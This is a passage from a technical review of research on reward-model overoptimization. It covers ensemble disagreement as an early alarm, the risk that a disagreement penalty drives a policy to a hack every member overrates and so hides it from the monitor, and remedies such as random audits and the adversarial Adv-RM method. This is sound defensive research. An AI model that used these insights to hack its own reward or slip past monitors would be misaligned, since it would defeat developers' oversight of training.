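The first row is the best evidence so far that disagreement grows along with overrating, and it comes from members that share a backbone. But a high correlation doesn't mean the alarm is early, because two curves that both rise throughout a run will nearly always correlate strongly. In the toy case, the gap between the average score and the gold score is L²/4, and the variance is also proportional to L². The correlation between them is therefore exactly 1 for both sets of slopes, although one alarm comes in time and the other comes after most of the gain has been lost.

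The gap between the members' scores and the gold score also starts to open long before the gold score falls. In the toy example, the members already overrate the answers by one point when the gold score peaks. Even a signal that tracks the gap perfectly therefore needs a threshold, and the right threshold depends on how large the gap can grow before the gold score stops rising.

On TL;DR, disagreement among the 3-billion-parameter members tended to fall as the gap widened, so an alarm triggered by rising disagreement might never have gone off. Raising the number of members from three to five didn't produce a consistent increase in disagreement. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a reward model's size matters more than the number of members, which fits what Eisenstein and colleagues found with T5. But the smaller members differed from the larger ones in more than size, because they came from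 OpenLLaMA, an open reproduction of LLaMA.

Sahoo and colleagues defined the onset of reward hacking in each of their three runs as the first step at which the gap between proxy and true reward exceeded the 75th percentile of all positive gaps. They could compute this threshold only after the runs ended, and a developer can't observe the gap in deployment. The three policies crossed the threshold in order of average disagreement, highest first, but Sahoo and colleagues label the onsets "earliest", "middle" and "latest" without giving step numbers.

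None of these three studies reports how far ahead of the peak in gold reward a disagreement alarm would go off, or its false-alarm rate. Their results support the claim that disagreement usually grows during a run that overoptimizes, though TL;DR is a clear exception. We still don't know whether disagreement grows enough before the peak to be a useful warning.

### Why a threshold may not carry over

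Even if researchers found a good threshold for one set of runs, it might fail on the next, because several things besides error change the level of disagreement.

Disagreement can rise because the scale of the rewards grows. PPO implementations often divide rewards by their running standard deviation to keep their size steady. Zhang and colleagues found that this standard deviation kept growing during optimization, so dividing by it gradually shrank the rewards and hindered learning. They got better results without the division. If the ensemble members' scores stretch in the same way, the variance among them grows too, even though each member ranks the responses as before. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* recommends comparing raw scores with scores on a common scale, and calls a trend that disappears on the common scale "a units artifact".

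Noisy labels raise the initial level of disagreement, as Coste and colleagues saw, but probably not by increasing the scale of the scores. When a quarter of the labels for a clear-cut pair are wrong, the best prediction is 75%, which corresponds to a score gap of log 3, or about 1.1. Clean labels would support a much larger gap, so noise should compress the scores. The extra variance more likely comes from members fitting the wrong labels in different ways.

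Setting the threshold as a multiple of the starting level of disagreement, as suggested earlier, discards useful information. The noisy labels that raised the starting level also made overoptimization easier to observe, so in those experiments a high starting level went with a higher risk.

Dividing by a starting value can also produce misleadingly large numbers when that value is close to zero. Sahoo and colleagues divided each reward by its starting value before taking the gap, and in one run the gap reached about −3,000,000. The policy probably solved no problems at the first measurement, which left only the constant of about 0.00000012 that they add to avoid dividing by zero. An accuracy of 36% divided by that constant is about 3 million. Similarly, if an ensemble's members agreed almost perfectly at the start, small fluctuations in their disagreement would look like enormous multiples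 of the starting value.

Disagreement also comes from constants that differ from prompt to prompt, which Bradley-Terry training leaves undetermined. The expected disagreement on a prompt is the sum of this part and a part from errors that depend on the response. If the constants contribute 4 and the response errors grow from 0.2 to 0.6, the part that matters triples, but the total rises only about 10%, from 4.2 to 4.6. If each batch contains different prompts, the part from the constants will also vary between batches and may set off false alarms.

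Training speed also varies between set-ups. Coste and colleagues ran PPO for 6,000 steps instead of 3,000 with their largest reward models because the policy improved more slowly against them. A lead of 500 steps in one set-up might therefore be equivalent to one of 1,000 steps in another.

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, October 2026) reported that the onset of detectable reward hacking in coding tasks varies substantially even across repeated runs of the same recipe. The initial share of hacked answers didn't by itself determine the onset. If reward-model overoptimization behaves similarly, a lead measured in one run is weak evidence of the lead in the next, and researchers should report the spread of leads over many runs.

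### Simpler alarms

The case for disagreement would be stronger if it gave a better warning than the numbers developers already have. In the toy case with fixed slopes, it gives the same warning as the average score. The standard deviation in the first ensemble is always 8.2% of that average, so an alarm on the average can be set to go off at the same moment. Disagreement adds information only when it grows relative to the average score, as it does when one member has learned the limit on length.

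A KL limit is a serious alternative to a disagreement alarm. A developer who always uses the same optimization method can set the limit from earlier runs, and Gao and colleagues found that gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for policies of quite different sizes. But KL rises steadily whether or not quality does, and a limit set for best-of-n doesn't transfer to PPO. A fair test would tune both alarms on the same earlier runs and compare them on new ones.

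Monitoring for particular habits takes even less computation. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, summaries doubled in length and about half the answers turned into lists. A simple count would have caught both without any reward model, but the developer has to guess the hack in advance. A count can also help show whether disagreement adds any information beyond length. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* suggests checking the relation between disagreement and error separately for short and long responses, and for different tasks and initial scores. If the relation disappears among responses of similar length, the developer could just monitor length instead.

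The last-layer measure is the most similar alternative to ensemble disagreement, since it also aims to detect unfamiliar responses but needs only one reward model. Its correlation with the gap was slightly higher than that of the 7-billion-parameter ensemble on the dialogues and clearly higher on TL;DR. It also rose with the gap when Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with 3-billion-parameter policies and reward models. As with the ensemble, they don't report that it rose before gold reward fell, so the same doubts about timing apply.

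Developers could also ask people to compare outputs from the current policy and an earlier checkpoint. With 400 comparisons, the standard error of the win rate is 2.5 points, so a fall from 50% to 45% would be two standard errors. Checking every 100 steps of a 1,500-step run would take 6,000 comparisons, far fewer than the 46,000 that Coste and colleagues used to train their reward models. This method can also produce false alarms. If quality stayed level throughout, 15 independent checks at that threshold would produce at least one alarm in about 29% of runs. Still, unlike disagreement, human checks can reveal an error that every reward model shares.

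Deng and colleagues predict hacking before a run begins. They fit a simulator of how hacking develops to a handful of smaller runs, then use it to predict a distribution over the step at which hacking will begin under a new recipe. When they used the simulator to choose the order of training tasks, they found an order that allowed the model to train for 96.6% longer without hacking than a comparison curriculum over the same scenarios. The method requires detecting hacking in the smaller runs. This is often possible for coding tasks, but a subtle decline in essay quality is much harder to detect automatically.

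### When training also penalizes disagreement

A developer who penalizes disagreement during training, as Singha does, may want to keep monitoring it, but the penalty changes how to interpret low disagreement.

Take three responses and three members, with a penalty weight of 0.1:

| Response | Members' scores | Mean | Variance | Penalized score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 2 |
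| Hack that divides the members | 1, 3, 5 | 3.0 | 2.67 | 2.73 | 0 |
| Hack that all members overrate | 2.9, 2.9, 2.9 | 2.9 | 0 | 2.9 | 0 |

Optimizing the mean reward favours the hack that ensemble members disagree about, and its variance of 2.67 might set off an alarm. With the variance penalty, the policy moves to the hack that every member overrates, so the variance falls to zero but the answers are as bad as before. If that shared hack weren't available, a larger penalty of about 0.4 would make the honest answer win, and the developer would have both low disagreement and a good policy. The two outcomes look the same on a chart of ensemble disagreement.

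An example with invented rates shows how much information the monitor loses when a penalty is used. Suppose that half of all runs overoptimize. Without a penalty, the disagreement curve stays flat in 80% of healthy runs and 20% of overoptimized ones, so a run with a flat curve has an 80% chance of being healthy. With a penalty, the curve stays flat in 95% of healthy runs and 90% of overoptimized ones, so that chance falls to 51%, barely above the initial 50%. The penalty may well have made overoptimization rarer, which would improve the odds, but the developer can no longer tell from the curve whether it did.

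Zhang and colleagues' method, AdvPO, uses their last-layer uncertainty measure to train the policy against the most pessimistic scoring layer that is still plausible given the preference data. In their synthetic experiment, uncertainty rose significantly under ordinary PPO but stayed stable under AdvPO, whose gold score also stayed high. Stable uncertainty therefore accompanied a good policy in this case, but the researchers knew the policy was good only because they had a gold model.

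The AdvPO experiments on human preferences had no gold model, and the researchers used flat uncertainty as a selection criterion. They chose among four strengths of pessimism by looking for stable uncertainty late in training and a high validation reward, and they picked the final checkpoint for high reward "without a continuous increase in uncertainty". This is close to using uncertainty as a stopping rule, but a policy that exploited a shared error could meet both criteria, because the validation reward comes from the proxy. The better evidence came from GPT-4's judgments, with human annotators deciding cases where its verdicts were inconsistent or tied. AdvPO's answers were preferred to PPO's in 31% of dialogues and PPO's in 20%, with the rest ties. On TL;DR the figures were 75% and 18%.

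Deng and colleagues raise a similar concern about coding, where interventions during training give models an incentive to disguise their hacks. With reward models, the problem can arise without deliberate disguise, because optimization lowers disagreement when the objective penalizes it, and can do so by finding errors on which the ensemble members agree.

A developer who wants both a penalty and a monitor could hold some ensemble members out of the training objective and compare their average score with that of the members used in it. The two averages would diverge if the policy exploited errors that only the members used in training made. But if all the members come from one backbone, a response that the members used in training all overrate will probably be overrated by the held-out members too.

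## Whether disagreement marks the responses that are wrong

After an alarm, the developer still has to find out which responses the reward models overrate, usually by asking people to compare some of the policy's latest responses. Human comparisons are expensive, so the obvious plan is to collect them where the ensemble members disagree most. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) describes this as the most common way to choose comparisons by uncertainty.

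To mark which responses are wrong, disagreement has to be higher on the bad responses than on the good ones in the same batch. An alarm only needs average disagreement to rise as the run goes wrong. Suppose the ensemble's variance is about 0.5 for every response early in a run and about 1.5 for every response later. The average has tripled, so an alarm could work, but the developer can't use the variance to pick out the bad responses in the later batch.

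### Gleave and Irving's test

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, measured how well disagreement tracks error on single comparisons. They built ensembles from backbones of 117 million, 417 million and 1.3 billion parameters, all small versions of DeepMind's Gopher language model. The members of an ensemble started from the same backbone, but each got a new, random scoring layer. They then fine-tuned each member's whole network on comparisons of summaries. To make the members differ more, they also bootstrapped the data, so that each comparison had an equal chance of counting double or not at all for each member.

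To know the true error, Gleave and Irving trained an oracle labeler on all the human comparisons and treated its predicted probabilities as the truth. The ensembles learned from a subset of the comparisons, with labels drawn at random according to those probabilities. The error on a comparison was the KL divergence between the ensemble's prediction and the oracle's, and the disagreement was the variance of the members' predicted probabilities. (Unlike raw scores, these probabilities don't depend on the members' arbitrary constants.)

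The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three ensemble members and rose to 0.36 with 42. Even with 42 members, disagreement explained only about 13% of the variation in error (0.36 squared). If disagreement and error were jointly normal after rescaling, a developer who labelled the 10% of comparisons with the most disagreement would find about 25% of the worst 10% of errors, compared with 10% if they chose comparisons at random.

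Gleave and Irving extrapolate that ensembles of thousands might be good enough, which seems optimistic. Part of the improvement from 3 to 42 members presumably comes from estimating the variance more precisely. For normally distributed predictions, the relative error of that estimate falls from 100% to 22%, so adding thousands more members would remove little further noise. The bigger problem is probably that the members often agree where they are wrong.

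The researchers also tested whether ensemble disagreement helps choose which comparisons to label. They repeatedly drew 16 comparisons at random from the Reddit summarization data and picked one to label, until a 417-million-parameter ensemble had 4,096 labels. Across five seeds, picking the comparison with the highest variance did not significantly improve accuracy over picking at random. Neither did picking the comparison whose prediction was closest to 50%, or letting a randomly chosen member's scores decide. The result was the same on summaries of news articles, which were unlike the training data.

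Gleave and Irving suspect the shared backbone, but they didn't test ensembles with several backbones. Noisy labels may also have contributed. Even their largest reward model, trained on all the human comparisons, predicted only about 65% of people's choices, so a single label carries little information whichever comparison the developer has labeled. They also acknowledge that random selection may be unusually strong for summarization.

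The experiment provides only limited evidence about overoptimization. The summaries came from a fixed dataset, while a policy late in training produces more unusual responses, on which the members' errors may be larger and easier to detect. However, the oracle was trained on the same human comparisons as the members and may make the same mistakes, so the correlation with true error could be lower than 0.36.

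### Robots and video games

Choosing comparisons by disagreement had worked better in earlier experiments. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games, using people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. Their ensembles had three reward models, none of which started from a pretrained language model. They drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed and asked people to compare the pairs on which the models' predictions varied most.

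To check whether choosing pairs by disagreement helped, Christiano and colleagues kept the ensemble but chose the pairs at random. They used 700 labels for each robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game, all computed from the task's true reward, and averaged the results over three to five runs. They concede that choosing by disagreement made performance worse in some tasks. Gleave and Irving read the same results as showing an improvement in around three quarters of the tasks.

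That contrast fits the idea that a shared backbone makes disagreement less informative, but doesn't prove it. The labels in the 2017 comparison contained no human noise, and the clips kept changing because they came from agents that were still learning. Either difference could make well-chosen labels more useful. Results also vary within robotics. In a simulated control task, *LEMUR* (2026) chose the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times larger than needed and found only a modest gain over uniform sampling.

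### Tests with policies in training

For overoptimization, well-chosen labels need to produce a better policy, which isn't the same as producing a more accurate reward model. Two studies from 2026 use ensemble disagreement to decide which prompts to prioritize during training, and both measure the resulting policy.

The smaller study is a pilot in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy. The researchers trained two versions of the policy for three rounds with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a policy directly from comparisons. One version used the prompts on which the reward models disagreed most, and the other used an equal number of random prompts. A reward model outside the ensemble scored both versions on 120 prompts. The version trained on high-disagreement prompts scored higher by 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002 in three pairs of runs.

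The mean difference is 0.023, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.023 to 0.069, so the pilot neither shows a benefit nor rules out a useful one. With three seeds, the differences can have only eight combinations of signs, so even a clear win on every seed gives a two-sided p-value of 0.25 in the exact test that the researchers used. The p-value can fall below 0.05 only with at least six seeds.

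A more basic limitation is that the labels came from the ensemble's own average score, so they repeated whatever error the members shared. The pilot therefore tests whether disagreement picks out useful training prompts, but not whether human labels on those prompts would correct the reward models.

#### A positive result

Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, report better results with policies of 1 to 8 billion parameters. In each round the policy writes 20 responses to every prompt in a batch, and each ensemble member votes for its favourite. If a share p_j of the members votes for response j, the disagreement on that prompt is the vote entropy,

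−Σ p_j · log p_j.

With ten members, the entropy of the votes (in nats) is 0 if they all choose the same response, 0.69 if they split evenly between two, and 2.30 if they all choose differently. A vote depends only on how a member ranks the responses, so members can't falsely appear to disagree because they score on different scales or add different constants to their scores for all responses to a prompt.

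An automatic threshold on vote entropy then divides the batch. For prompts above the threshold, an oracle compares two responses, and both the policy and the ensemble are trained on the result. For the rest, the ensemble labels the pair it is most confident about, and only the policy is trained on that label, because training the ensemble on its own labels could gradually corrupt it.

The closest competitor, SEA, also uses an ensemble but doesn't choose prompts by disagreement. The win rates below come from AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that uses a language model as judge and corrects for answer length.

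| Policy | Oracle labels, AERO | Oracle labels, SEA | Win rate, AERO | Win rate, SEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion | 27,300 | 45,300 | 11.7% | 11.5% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 31,500 | 45,300 | 15.3% | 14.2% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 18,300 | 27,300 | 44.4% | 44.4% |

AERO matched or slightly beat SEA with 30% to 40% fewer labels, though the 8-billion-parameter result comes from one run. To test whether disagreement was responsible, Singhal and colleagues retrained the smallest policy, sending the same share of prompts to the oracle but choosing them at random. Over three seeds, choosing by disagreement gave a higher average win rate at every number of labels, and it did better in all three pairs of runs. Three seeds is also a small sample, but this is the best evidence that disagreement can help choose which prompts to label in language-model training.

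It is less clear why AERO succeeded where Gleave and Irving failed. AERO's oracle was a reward model that always gave the same answer, so label noise couldn't hide the benefit of good selection. Its responses also came from the current policy, and it still used the prompts that the oracle never saw. Testing the method with human labels would show how much its success depends on the oracle's consistency. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) gives a reason for caution. It compared active and random selection in online DPO at equal budgets and found random selection hard to beat. However, its active selection used the policy's own uncertainty and the gap between rewards, not ensemble disagreement.

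AERO is also vulnerable to errors that all ensemble members share. If every member overrates long answers, the ensemble will label them as better with high confidence, and AERO won't send those prompts to the oracle. This hack did not take hold in the experiments, where the Llama policies' answers became 11% and 16% shorter on average and the Qwen policy's only 6% longer. Continual retraining on new oracle labels may have helped, since labels that expose a bias on one prompt can correct it on others.

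### What fresh labels can gain

A developer who stops at an alarm and collects labels can retrain the reward model and then continue. Gao and colleagues estimated what this is worth from their scaling law for reinforcement learning, in which the gold score after a distance d = √KL is d(α − β log d). Suppose the developer divides the distance into k equal rounds and trains a new reward model on fresh comparisons for each. If every round follows the same curve, the total is

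k · (d/k) · (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d) + βd log k.

The gain from relabeling is therefore βd log k. With the earlier illustrative values, α = 1 and β = 0.25, a single round peaks at d ≈ 20.1 with a gold score of 5.0. Stopping halfway, at d ≈ 10, gives 4.25, or 85% of the peak. If the developer then relabels and covers the same distance again, the second round adds another 4.25, for a total of 8.5. The gain over one long round is 0.25 · 20.1 · log 2, or about 3.5.

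If a premature alarm comes halfway to the peak, the developer loses 15% of the possible gain by ending training there, but very little by pausing to collect labels.

The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, but Gao and colleagues didn't test either assumption for repeated relabeling. They expect the formula to fail when the rounds become too short, and it also lets the gold score grow without limit as k increases, which can't be right. The growth law that Aouad and colleagues found suggests a much smaller benefit from data alone, since doubling 100,000 comparisons would raise the peak by only about 3%. Relabeling can do better only if taking the new comparisons from the policy's current responses helps a great deal.

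Christiano and colleagues found evidence that disagreement does mark the responses that are wrong. When they collected all their labels at the start of training, the learned reward captured only part of the true reward, and the agent performed poorly. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't score any, so the rallies went on almost endlessly.

But the developer's choice of which responses to label is as important as when to label them, because new labels can reduce β only by correcting the errors that cause it. If half of β came from errors that the new labels did not correct, and the other half followed the formula, the gain in the example would fall from 3.5 to about 1.7.

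### Labelling where the members agree

A developer who labels only the responses on which members disagree will miss those that every member overrates. Suppose 100 of the policy's 1,000 latest answers are padded, and all members give them similarly high scores. If the developer labels the 100 answers with the most disagreement, that set may include none of the padded ones. A random sample of 100 would include about ten.

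This blind spot is worse when the ensemble members share a frozen backbone. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) collects preferences using an ensemble of small networks on top of one such backbone, and measures uncertainty as the standard deviation of their scores. This needs little computation, but if the backbone gives two answers the same features, further training cannot make the members disagree about which is better.

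One variant of AERO also sent the oracle some low-disagreement prompts, choosing those on which even the ensemble's most confident label fell below a threshold. This raised the number of labels from about 27,000 to 38,000, and the policy did slightly worse. But the variant doesn't test a remedy for shared errors, because members that share an error can also be confident in it, and the threshold excludes prompts with confident labels. Finding such errors requires labeling prompts that are selected without relying on disagreement or low confidence.

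#### Random audits

The simplest remedy is to label some responses at random. If a hack appears in a fraction p of responses, about 3/p random labels give a 95% chance of including at least one example. That is 30 labels for a hack in 10% of responses and 300 for a hack in 1%. At five minutes per comparison, as Gleave and Irving assume, 300 labels take 25 hours. The developer would need several examples, and probably several raters, to recognize a pattern.

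A checker finds fewer errors per hour by labeling random responses than by labeling disputed ones. With Kohli's nine judges, a checker would find an error in roughly every third disputed item and every eleventh unanimous one. Finding an error among the unanimous items would therefore take about four times as long, but checking only disputed items would miss every error in the unanimous ones.

The loss in efficiency may still be small. Suppose a label chosen by disagreement is worth 1.5 random labels, which saves a third of the labels. If the developer moves 20% of the budget to random responses, the average value per label falls from 1.5 to 1.4, a loss of about 7%. In Gleave and Irving's experiment, where disagreement gave no advantage, a random audit would not have reduced efficiency.

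#### Audits of the highest-scoring responses

Overrating is easier to detect by labelling the highest-scoring responses, because selecting for high scores favours responses with large positive errors. In the earlier normal model with five members and a correlation of 0.8 between their errors, the ensemble overrated the highest-scoring of 32 responses by 1.28 points on average. The average would be zero for a response chosen at random or by disagreement.

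Having people compare the selected response with an ordinary one can reveal the error. The selected response has an average score of 2.81 but an average true quality of 1.53. If the ordinary response has a score and true quality of zero, and people choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, the ensemble predicts that the selected response will win about 94% of the time, but people prefer it only about 82% of the time. With 100 comparisons, the standard error is about four points, so this 12-point gap would be clear. For the ensemble with a correlation of 0.1, the gap would be only five points. A few hundred labels could therefore show which ensemble is more reliable, whereas choosing by disagreement would favor the wrong one.

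These audits can also give a rough preview of what more training will favour, if each audited response is the best of 32 from the current policy. People may then reject some of these responses before the policy regularly produces others like them. The preview is imperfect in reinforcement learning because later updates can lead to responses that the current policy almost never writes.

*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) describes Adv-RM, a 2025 method that trains a generator to produce responses that one reward model scores highly and a second does not. Searching for such responses should find overrated ones faster than measuring disagreement alone, but it too will miss a response that both reward models overrate.

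Auditing top-scoring responses can't replace auditing random ones, because reward models also underrate good responses. *DERAIL* (2020) describes how this error can sustain itself in reinforcement learning from preferences. If the reward model gives a good but unfamiliar behaviour a low score, training steers the policy away from it. The behaviour then stops appearing among the candidates for labelling, so nobody can correct the score. A developer can counter this by drawing part of the random audit from the initial policy, or from the current policy sampled with more randomness.

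*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* recommends checking whether such audits are worthwhile for a given ensemble by plotting disagreement against error, as measured by an independent judge, and looking for responses with low disagreement and high error. If labels on randomly chosen responses keep revealing such cases, the developer should shift more of the budget away from disputed responses. If they rarely do, disagreement is a reasonable guide for now, though the developer would have to repeat the check as the policy changes.

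## Whether more varied members restore the warning

If ensemble members fail together because they share a backbone, the obvious fix is to build them from several backbones. In the earlier formulas, lowering the correlation between members' errors makes the mean score more accurate and raises the expected disagreement, as long as the errors themselves don't grow. An alarm based on disagreement would then have a larger signal to detect. The benefit depends on how much of the shared error each kind of variety converts into error specific to individual members.

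The options below are ordered by how much the ensemble members share, from most to least. A developer can combine the last option with any of the others.

| What differs between members | What they still share |
|---|---|
| Scoring layer | Internal features, comparisons |
| Small adapters inside the network | Frozen backbone weights, comparisons |
| Fine-tuning seed | Pretrained starting weights, comparisons |
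| Pretraining seed | Architecture, source of the pretraining text, comparisons |
| Model family | Often the comparisons, probably much of the pretraining text |
| Preference data | Biases that the raters have in common |

### Several members from one backbone

In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) put three linear scoring layers, or heads, on one 1.3-billion-parameter network and used the lowest of the three scores as the reward. They ran PPO long enough that, with a single reward model, the gold score rose and then fell. The three heads kept the gold score from falling about as well as three separately fine-tuned reward models did.

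This could mean that the heads differed enough, or that the separate models differed too little for the separation to matter. Ahmed and colleagues didn't measure how correlated the errors were. They also stopped at three members, saying that earlier work had found no gain from more, although Coste and colleagues had found four clearly better than three.

When the network under the heads is frozen, training changes only each head's weights w, and the head scores a response with features h as w·h. If two compared responses differ in features by δ, the training loss is −log σ(w·δ), and its gradient is −(1 − σ(w·δ))·δ. Plain gradient descent therefore moves w only along the feature differences in the data. In any direction that no comparison covers, each head keeps its random starting weights, so the heads disagree about responses that are unusual in that direction. In the covered directions,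 the loss is convex and further training pulls all the heads towards the same weights, so if the data leads to a wrong weight for length, every head will learn it.

*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* describes an ensemble of this kind, with ten heads on a frozen Gemma model and 2,048 trainable weights per head. Tens of thousands of comparisons would probably cover nearly all directions in such a small space, and much of the remaining disagreement would come from unfinished training.

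Adapters let each member vary more. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the backbone's weight matrices, and each member adds its own correction to them, the product of two thin matrices. Because the corrections are inside the network, two members can represent the same response differently. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) lists a 2023 LoRA ensemble by Zhai and colleagues among the methods that slow reward hacking but don't prevent it. This describes the effect on the policy but doesn't establish how much adapters reduce the correlation between members' errors.

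Eisenstein and colleagues compared ensembles of reward models that had different pretraining seeds with ensembles that shared a pretrained backbone and differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. Disagreement between models revealed less of their overrating when they shared a backbone.

### Whether separately built models err separately

The largest studies of shared error across model families concern language models that answer questions or act as judges, not trained reward models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from the HELM leaderboard and 349 models on 12,032 questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard. It counted only questions that both models in a pair got wrong, since two good models often agree just by being right. On HELM, the average pair gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time,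 compared with 33% for random guessing among the wrong options. On the Hugging Face questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

Shared origin mattered more in the Hugging Face data than on HELM. On HELM, a pair's agreement was 2.2 percentage points higher if both models came from the same company, and 13.5 points higher if both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. In the Hugging Face data, a shared company and base architecture together added 14.2 points, and higher accuracy added 5.0. But even there, pairs of average accuracy that shared neither gave the same wrong answer on about 40% of the questions both missed, three times the chance rate. Model names are also an unreliable guide to which models will make the same errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues know of no public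 link between them.

Their third test is closest to what a reward model does. Twenty language models rated how well resumes fitted job descriptions, and the researchers subtracted a human rating from each score to get the error. For models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between errors was about 0.65, and it was not significantly higher for models from the same company. At that correlation, an ensemble of any size would be equivalent to at most about 1.5 independent members. But the true correlation is probably lower, because mistakes in the human ratings look like errors the models share.

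Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity as the agreement between two models beyond what their accuracies alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two models each get 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions right. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 82% of the questions. If they actually agree on 90%, κ is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44. The full measure also uses the probabilities the models assign to each option.

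Researchers had nine language models judge the free-text answers of 39 others without seeing the correct answers. The score a judge gave a model correlated strongly with how similar the two were (0.84 on average). This is partly because better models resemble good judges more, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after controlling for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67%, although the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). If reward models behave the same way, an ensemble member from the policy's own model family will tend to overlook the policy's mistakes, and a member from another family would be worth including.

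Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that errors become more similar as models become more capable, even across developers. If more accurate reward models make fewer mistakes but share a larger fraction of them, low disagreement becomes a weaker sign that a response is good.

Kohli's panel of nine judges was equivalent to about two independent ones. The correlation between two judges' errors ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. By the formula for effective members, the least correlated pair is equivalent to 1.7 independent judges and the most correlated pair to 1.2, so two well-chosen judges provide most of what all nine do. A developer would do better to choose members by measured error correlation than by model family, although measuring it requires trustworthy labels.

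#### Poor votes can still contain dissent

Most of these studies test whether a panel's combined answer is right. An alarm only requires at least one member to disagree when that answer is wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a 2026 benchmark, reports that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. So in about nine out of ten cases where the vote was wrong, at least one model had given the right answer.

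The same calculation for Kohli's main dataset gives about four in five. Panels whose members are too correlated to vote well can still disagree on most of their mistakes, which is encouraging for using disagreement as an alarm. But members also often disagree when the vote is right, so the alarm would go off falsely many times, and a policy in training would be rewarded for avoiding disagreement.

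### The audit of August 2026

The easiest way to mix model families in a reward-model ensemble is to combine published reward models, but many of these belong to the same family. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) found that in December 2024, half of the top 30 entries on RewardBench, a leaderboard of reward models, were built on Llama 3 models. Five entries picked at random from those 30 would include at least two built on Llama 3 models about 84% of the time.

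In *BaseReward* (2025), adding a third reward model with a different backbone to an ensemble of two raised the ensemble's average accuracy on text from 80.7% to 82.7%. The added model was also the only one trained purely on text, so the gain may have come from its being better at text rather than from its different backbone.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* measures errors directly. Afrin and Shihab took three reward models built on DeBERTa (a small language model from Microsoft), one on Gemma and one on Mistral. A separate Llama-based reward model stood in for true quality. Two small language models, SmolLM2 and Qwen, wrote 32 responses to each of 200 test prompts. Each cell gives the SmolLM2 figure first and the Qwen figure second:

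| Panel | Effective members | Overrating of the selected response | Shortfall from the best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| One DeBERTa model | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.19 / 1.27 | 1.80 / 1.72 |
| First DeBERTa pair | 1.16 / 1.13 | 1.00 / 0.87 | 1.72 / 1.44 |
| Second DeBERTa pair | 1.10 / 1.09 | 1.03 / 1.06 | 1.64 / 1.63 |
| First pair plus Gemma and Mistral | 1.56 / 1.49 | 0.80 / 0.69 | 1.62 / 1.45 |

The panel of four was equivalent to about 1.5 independent members. Compared with the single model, it reduced overrating by 33% and 46%, but it reduced the shortfall in quality by only 10% and 16%. On Qwen's responses, a pair of DeBERTa models chose as well as the mixed panel did.

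Converting the effective sizes back to average correlations gives 0.72 to 0.83 for the DeBERTa pairs and 0.52 to 0.56 for the mixed panel. Afrin and Shihab state that the experiment can't support a comparison of single-family and mixed-family panels, because both pairs were DeBERTa pairs and the only mixed panel was also the only larger one. The mixed panel's lower correlations may therefore not come from mixing families.

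The outside judge's mistakes also make the members' errors look more correlated than they are. On SmolLM2's responses, the error variance of the four-member mean was 1.09, and the members' average error variance was about 1.70. If the judge contributed 0.5 to each figure, the true values would be 0.59 and 1.20, and the panel would be equivalent to about 2.0 independent members, rather than 1.6.

A second test avoids that problem by using grade-school math questions, whose answers the researchers could check. They scored the same 32 candidate answers per question with all 31 combinations of the five reward models. Averaging all five reduced the overrating of the selected answer by 0.107 compared with single members (95% interval 0.080 to 0.139). The five-member mean selected a correct answer for 10.0% of the 120 test questions, compared with about 7.2% for single members. A perfect judge would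 have reached 36.7%.

No other way of combining the scores reliably chose better answers than the plain mean. The best alternatives reached 10.8%, one more problem out of 120 than the mean. The generator rarely solved a problem, so the test could easily miss a modest advantage. The 31 combinations include three DeBERTa pairs and seven pairs from different families. Comparing these pairs could help show whether mixing families matters, but Afrin and Shihab report only averages for each panel size.

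### Searching for responses that split the members

Bukharin and colleagues use a second reward model to find the first one's errors and then retrain the first one on them. Their method, Adv-RM, works like this:

1. Put a target reward model R₁ and a second reward model R₂ on a common scale, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Train an attacking policy by reinforcement learning to maximize R₁(x, y) − λR₂(x, y), with λ between 8 and 12. If R₁ doesn't score the response above the initial policy's average for that prompt, the attacker gets a low reward instead.
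3. Keep only successful attacks whose value of R₁ − λR₂ lies at least 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary responses.
4. Pair each attack with an ordinary response that R₁ rates above average, and label the ordinary one as preferred. Add about 1,000 such pairs to the original comparisons and retrain R₁ from scratch.
5. Repeat the attack on the new R₁. After two rounds the attacks no longer succeeded.

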